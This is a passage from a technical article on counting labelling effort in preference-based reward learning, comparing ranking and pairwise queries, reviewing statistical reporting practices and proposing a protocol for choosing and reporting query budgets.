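When labellers do more than choose between two clips in a query, the number of queries is a poor measure of their work. The table shows how much information one answer can contain if there are no ties.

| Question | Clips viewed | Possible answers | Most bits | Pairs settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Best of 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.6 | 2 |
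| Rank 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Best of 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 4 |
| Rank 5 | 5 | 120 | 6.9 | 10 |
| Best of 16 | 16 | 16 | 4.0 | 15 |

Ranking three clips can reveal slightly more than picking the best of five. Consistent with this, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) reports that on a driving task and a lunar-lander task, learning from rankings of three clips worked as well after 25 queries as learning from the best of five. The two methods were equally efficient per query, but ranking required 75 clips rather than 125.

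The number of settled pairs overstates the information in a ranking. Ranking five clips settles ten pairs, but some of those answers follow from the others, so together they carry at most 6.9 bits. The Plackett-Luce model takes account of this by treating a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining option. For three clips, with A ranked first and C last,

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}+e^{R_C}} \times \frac{e^{R_B}}{e^{R_B}+e^{R_C}}$$

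If the rewards are 3, 2 and 1, this is 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49. With two clips, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

There is some theory on how much longer rankings help. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, note that earlier guarantees for ranking feedback failed to improve as the rankings got longer, and sometimes got worse. For an algorithm that chooses which options to show, they prove that after T queries with K options each, the policy's shortfall is at most of the order

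$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{TK}}$$

where d is the number of features and logarithmic factors are left out. Doubling K therefore halves the number of queries needed for a given guarantee. But the labeller views TK options in total, and by that measure the guarantee shows no saving. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee better than about d/(K√T), which leaves open whether longer rankings could reduce the total number of options viewed.

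The choice of unit can reverse a result. On a dataset of chatbot prompts called UltraFeedback, Pukdee and colleagues got the same reward-model accuracy from 2,048 pairs with N = 16 as from 8,192 pairs with N = 2:

| What is counted | N = 16 | N = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Responses generated | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Pairwise judgements, if the labeller works in pairs | 30,720 | 8,192 |

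N = 16 is four times as efficient when measured in stored pairs, but it takes nearly four times as many pairwise judgements. The paper estimates that finding the best of N responses takes about log₂ N comparisons, or four for N = 16, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. The tournament needs N − 1 comparisons, or 15 for N = 16, because every response except the winner has to lose once.

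Labelling time, measured with real people, is the best common unit for query budgets because queries with the same number of options can take very different amounts of time to answer. A person might pick the best of 16 images at a glance, but reading 16 long answers could take half an hour. Picking the best of 16 also settles 15 pairs, so storing only one of them discards the other 14.

Katkuri and colleagues gave each method four queries per round for 182 rounds, or 728 in all. Methods that compared pairs showed the model 1,456 images, while those that ranked five images at a time showed it 3,640. One of the pairwise methods, RL-VLM-F, asked the model for a written analysis before each answer, so it made two calls per query, or 1,456 in all. The extra images brought no clear benefit on the drawer-opening task. RL-VLM-F succeeded 92% of the time and the simpler pairwise method 89%, while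 ranking five images succeeded 81% or 89% of the time, depending on the formula used to train the reward model.

### Runs, averages and intervals

A few failed runs can decide the result of a small experiment. In another test, Katkuri and colleagues cut the feedback to one ranking of three images per round. Training on each ranking as a whole gave success rates of 0, 65, 15, 85 and 80% in five runs. Splitting each ranking into pairs gave 0, 95, 100, 0 and 80%.

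| Summary | Whole rankings | Split into pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 49% | 55% |
| Interquartile mean | 53% | 58% |
| Median | 65% | 80% |

The interquartile mean leaves out the top and bottom quarter of the runs, rounded down, and averages the rest. It drops one run at each end when there are five, and two when there are nine. Lee and colleagues used it in B-Pref with ten runs per method. It keeps one extreme result from dominating the average, but it can also hide a real weakness. One of PEBBLE's runs failed at closing a door, which lowered its mean to 80%, but its interquartile mean would be 100%, the same as RUNE's. Publishing every run, or at least the number of failures, avoids this problem.

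Both B-Pref and the reward-repair study calculate 95% intervals by bootstrapping. This method draws thousands of new sets of runs from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and averages each set. The interval covers the middle 95% of these averages. With few runs, the interval tends to be too narrow. For the mean of five runs with normally distributed results, it is over a third narrower than the standard t-interval.

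Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first used three runs per method, then added six more to check their conclusions. To limit computation, they used fewer rounds in the added runs on three of the four tasks, so the evidence is weaker for the largest budgets. On every task except traffic, PBRR was significantly better than each competing method in at least one round. That is a fairly lenient standard, because testing many rounds makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance. Choosing a single budget or summary figure in advance would make the test stricter.

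A paired test compares two methods run by run, using the same random seed, starting conditions or recordings for both. Pairing helps when these shared conditions make the methods do well or badly together. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, pairing halves the number of runs needed. If there is no correlation, pairing slightly reduces the chance of detecting a difference. Pairing is therefore most useful offline, where both methods can train on the same recordings and labels.

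Katkuri and colleagues compared the two ways of training on rankings in nine paired tests. One difference looked significant (p = 0.045). When the model ranked five images on a button-pressing task, training on whole rankings succeeded 26% of the time and training on split rankings 7%. But if there were no real differences, nine independent tests would still have a 37% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The Holm correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which raises it to 0.405.

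A non-significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equally good. The success rate was 49% with one ranking per round and 89% for the pairwise method with four queries per round, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.093). The 95% interval implied by that p-value runs from about −10 to +90 percentage points, so the experiment was too small to show whether the ranking method was nearly as good or far worse.

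### Budgets in recent papers

| Study | Comparisons or queries |
|---|---|
| OPRIDE, Yang and colleagues (2026) | As few as 10 |
| Taranovic and colleagues (2026) | 50 and 500 |
| Bai and colleagues (2025), one walking task | 100 to 1,000 |
| Ni and colleagues (2025), two tasks | 150, 250, 500 and 1,000 |
| Kang and Oh (2025) | 500 and 1,000 |
| Katkuri and colleagues (2026) | 728, and 182 on one task |
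| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) | Rounds of 361, 1,521 or 6,241 |
| Pukdee and colleagues (2026), artificial data | Up to 131,072 |
| Asghari and colleagues (2026) | Up to 200,000 |
| Aouad and colleagues (2026) | Ten budgets from 600 to 300,000 |

Several of the robot studies use only two budgets, which can't show where curves cross or whether they have levelled off. In the invented example, testing 50 and 500 comparisons would show A ahead at both and miss B's later lead. Testing 500 and 1,000 would show B overtaking A but miss most of A's early advantage. Older work has similar gaps. B-Pref lists budgets of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 for walking tasks, but only 10,000 and 20,000 for robot-arm tasks. Later methods learned some of those robot-arm tasks from a few hundred comparisons.

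### A short protocol

1. Run an existing method with random pairs and keep doubling the budget until two doublings in a row bring no measurable gain. Choose at least five budgets from this curve, including two on its steep part, before testing the new method.
2. Fix the environment steps, policy training and labelling schedule. Give every method the same number of tuning attempts, on other tasks or with labels that count towards the total.
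3. At each budget, run the new method with its own selection rule and with random pairs. Add the true-reward and zero-reward results.
4. Choose the main measure in advance, such as the number of comparisons needed to reach a normalised return of 0.8. Use the variation in the pilot runs to decide how many runs it requires.
5. Publish the full curves with intervals and the result of every run, and correct for the number of tests.
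6. Report requests, usable answers, clips viewed and labelling time, and list any labels from earlier tasks or other models separately.
7. State the range of budgets over which each method leads. For the invented example, the conclusion would be that A is better below about 570 comparisons and B is better above that.
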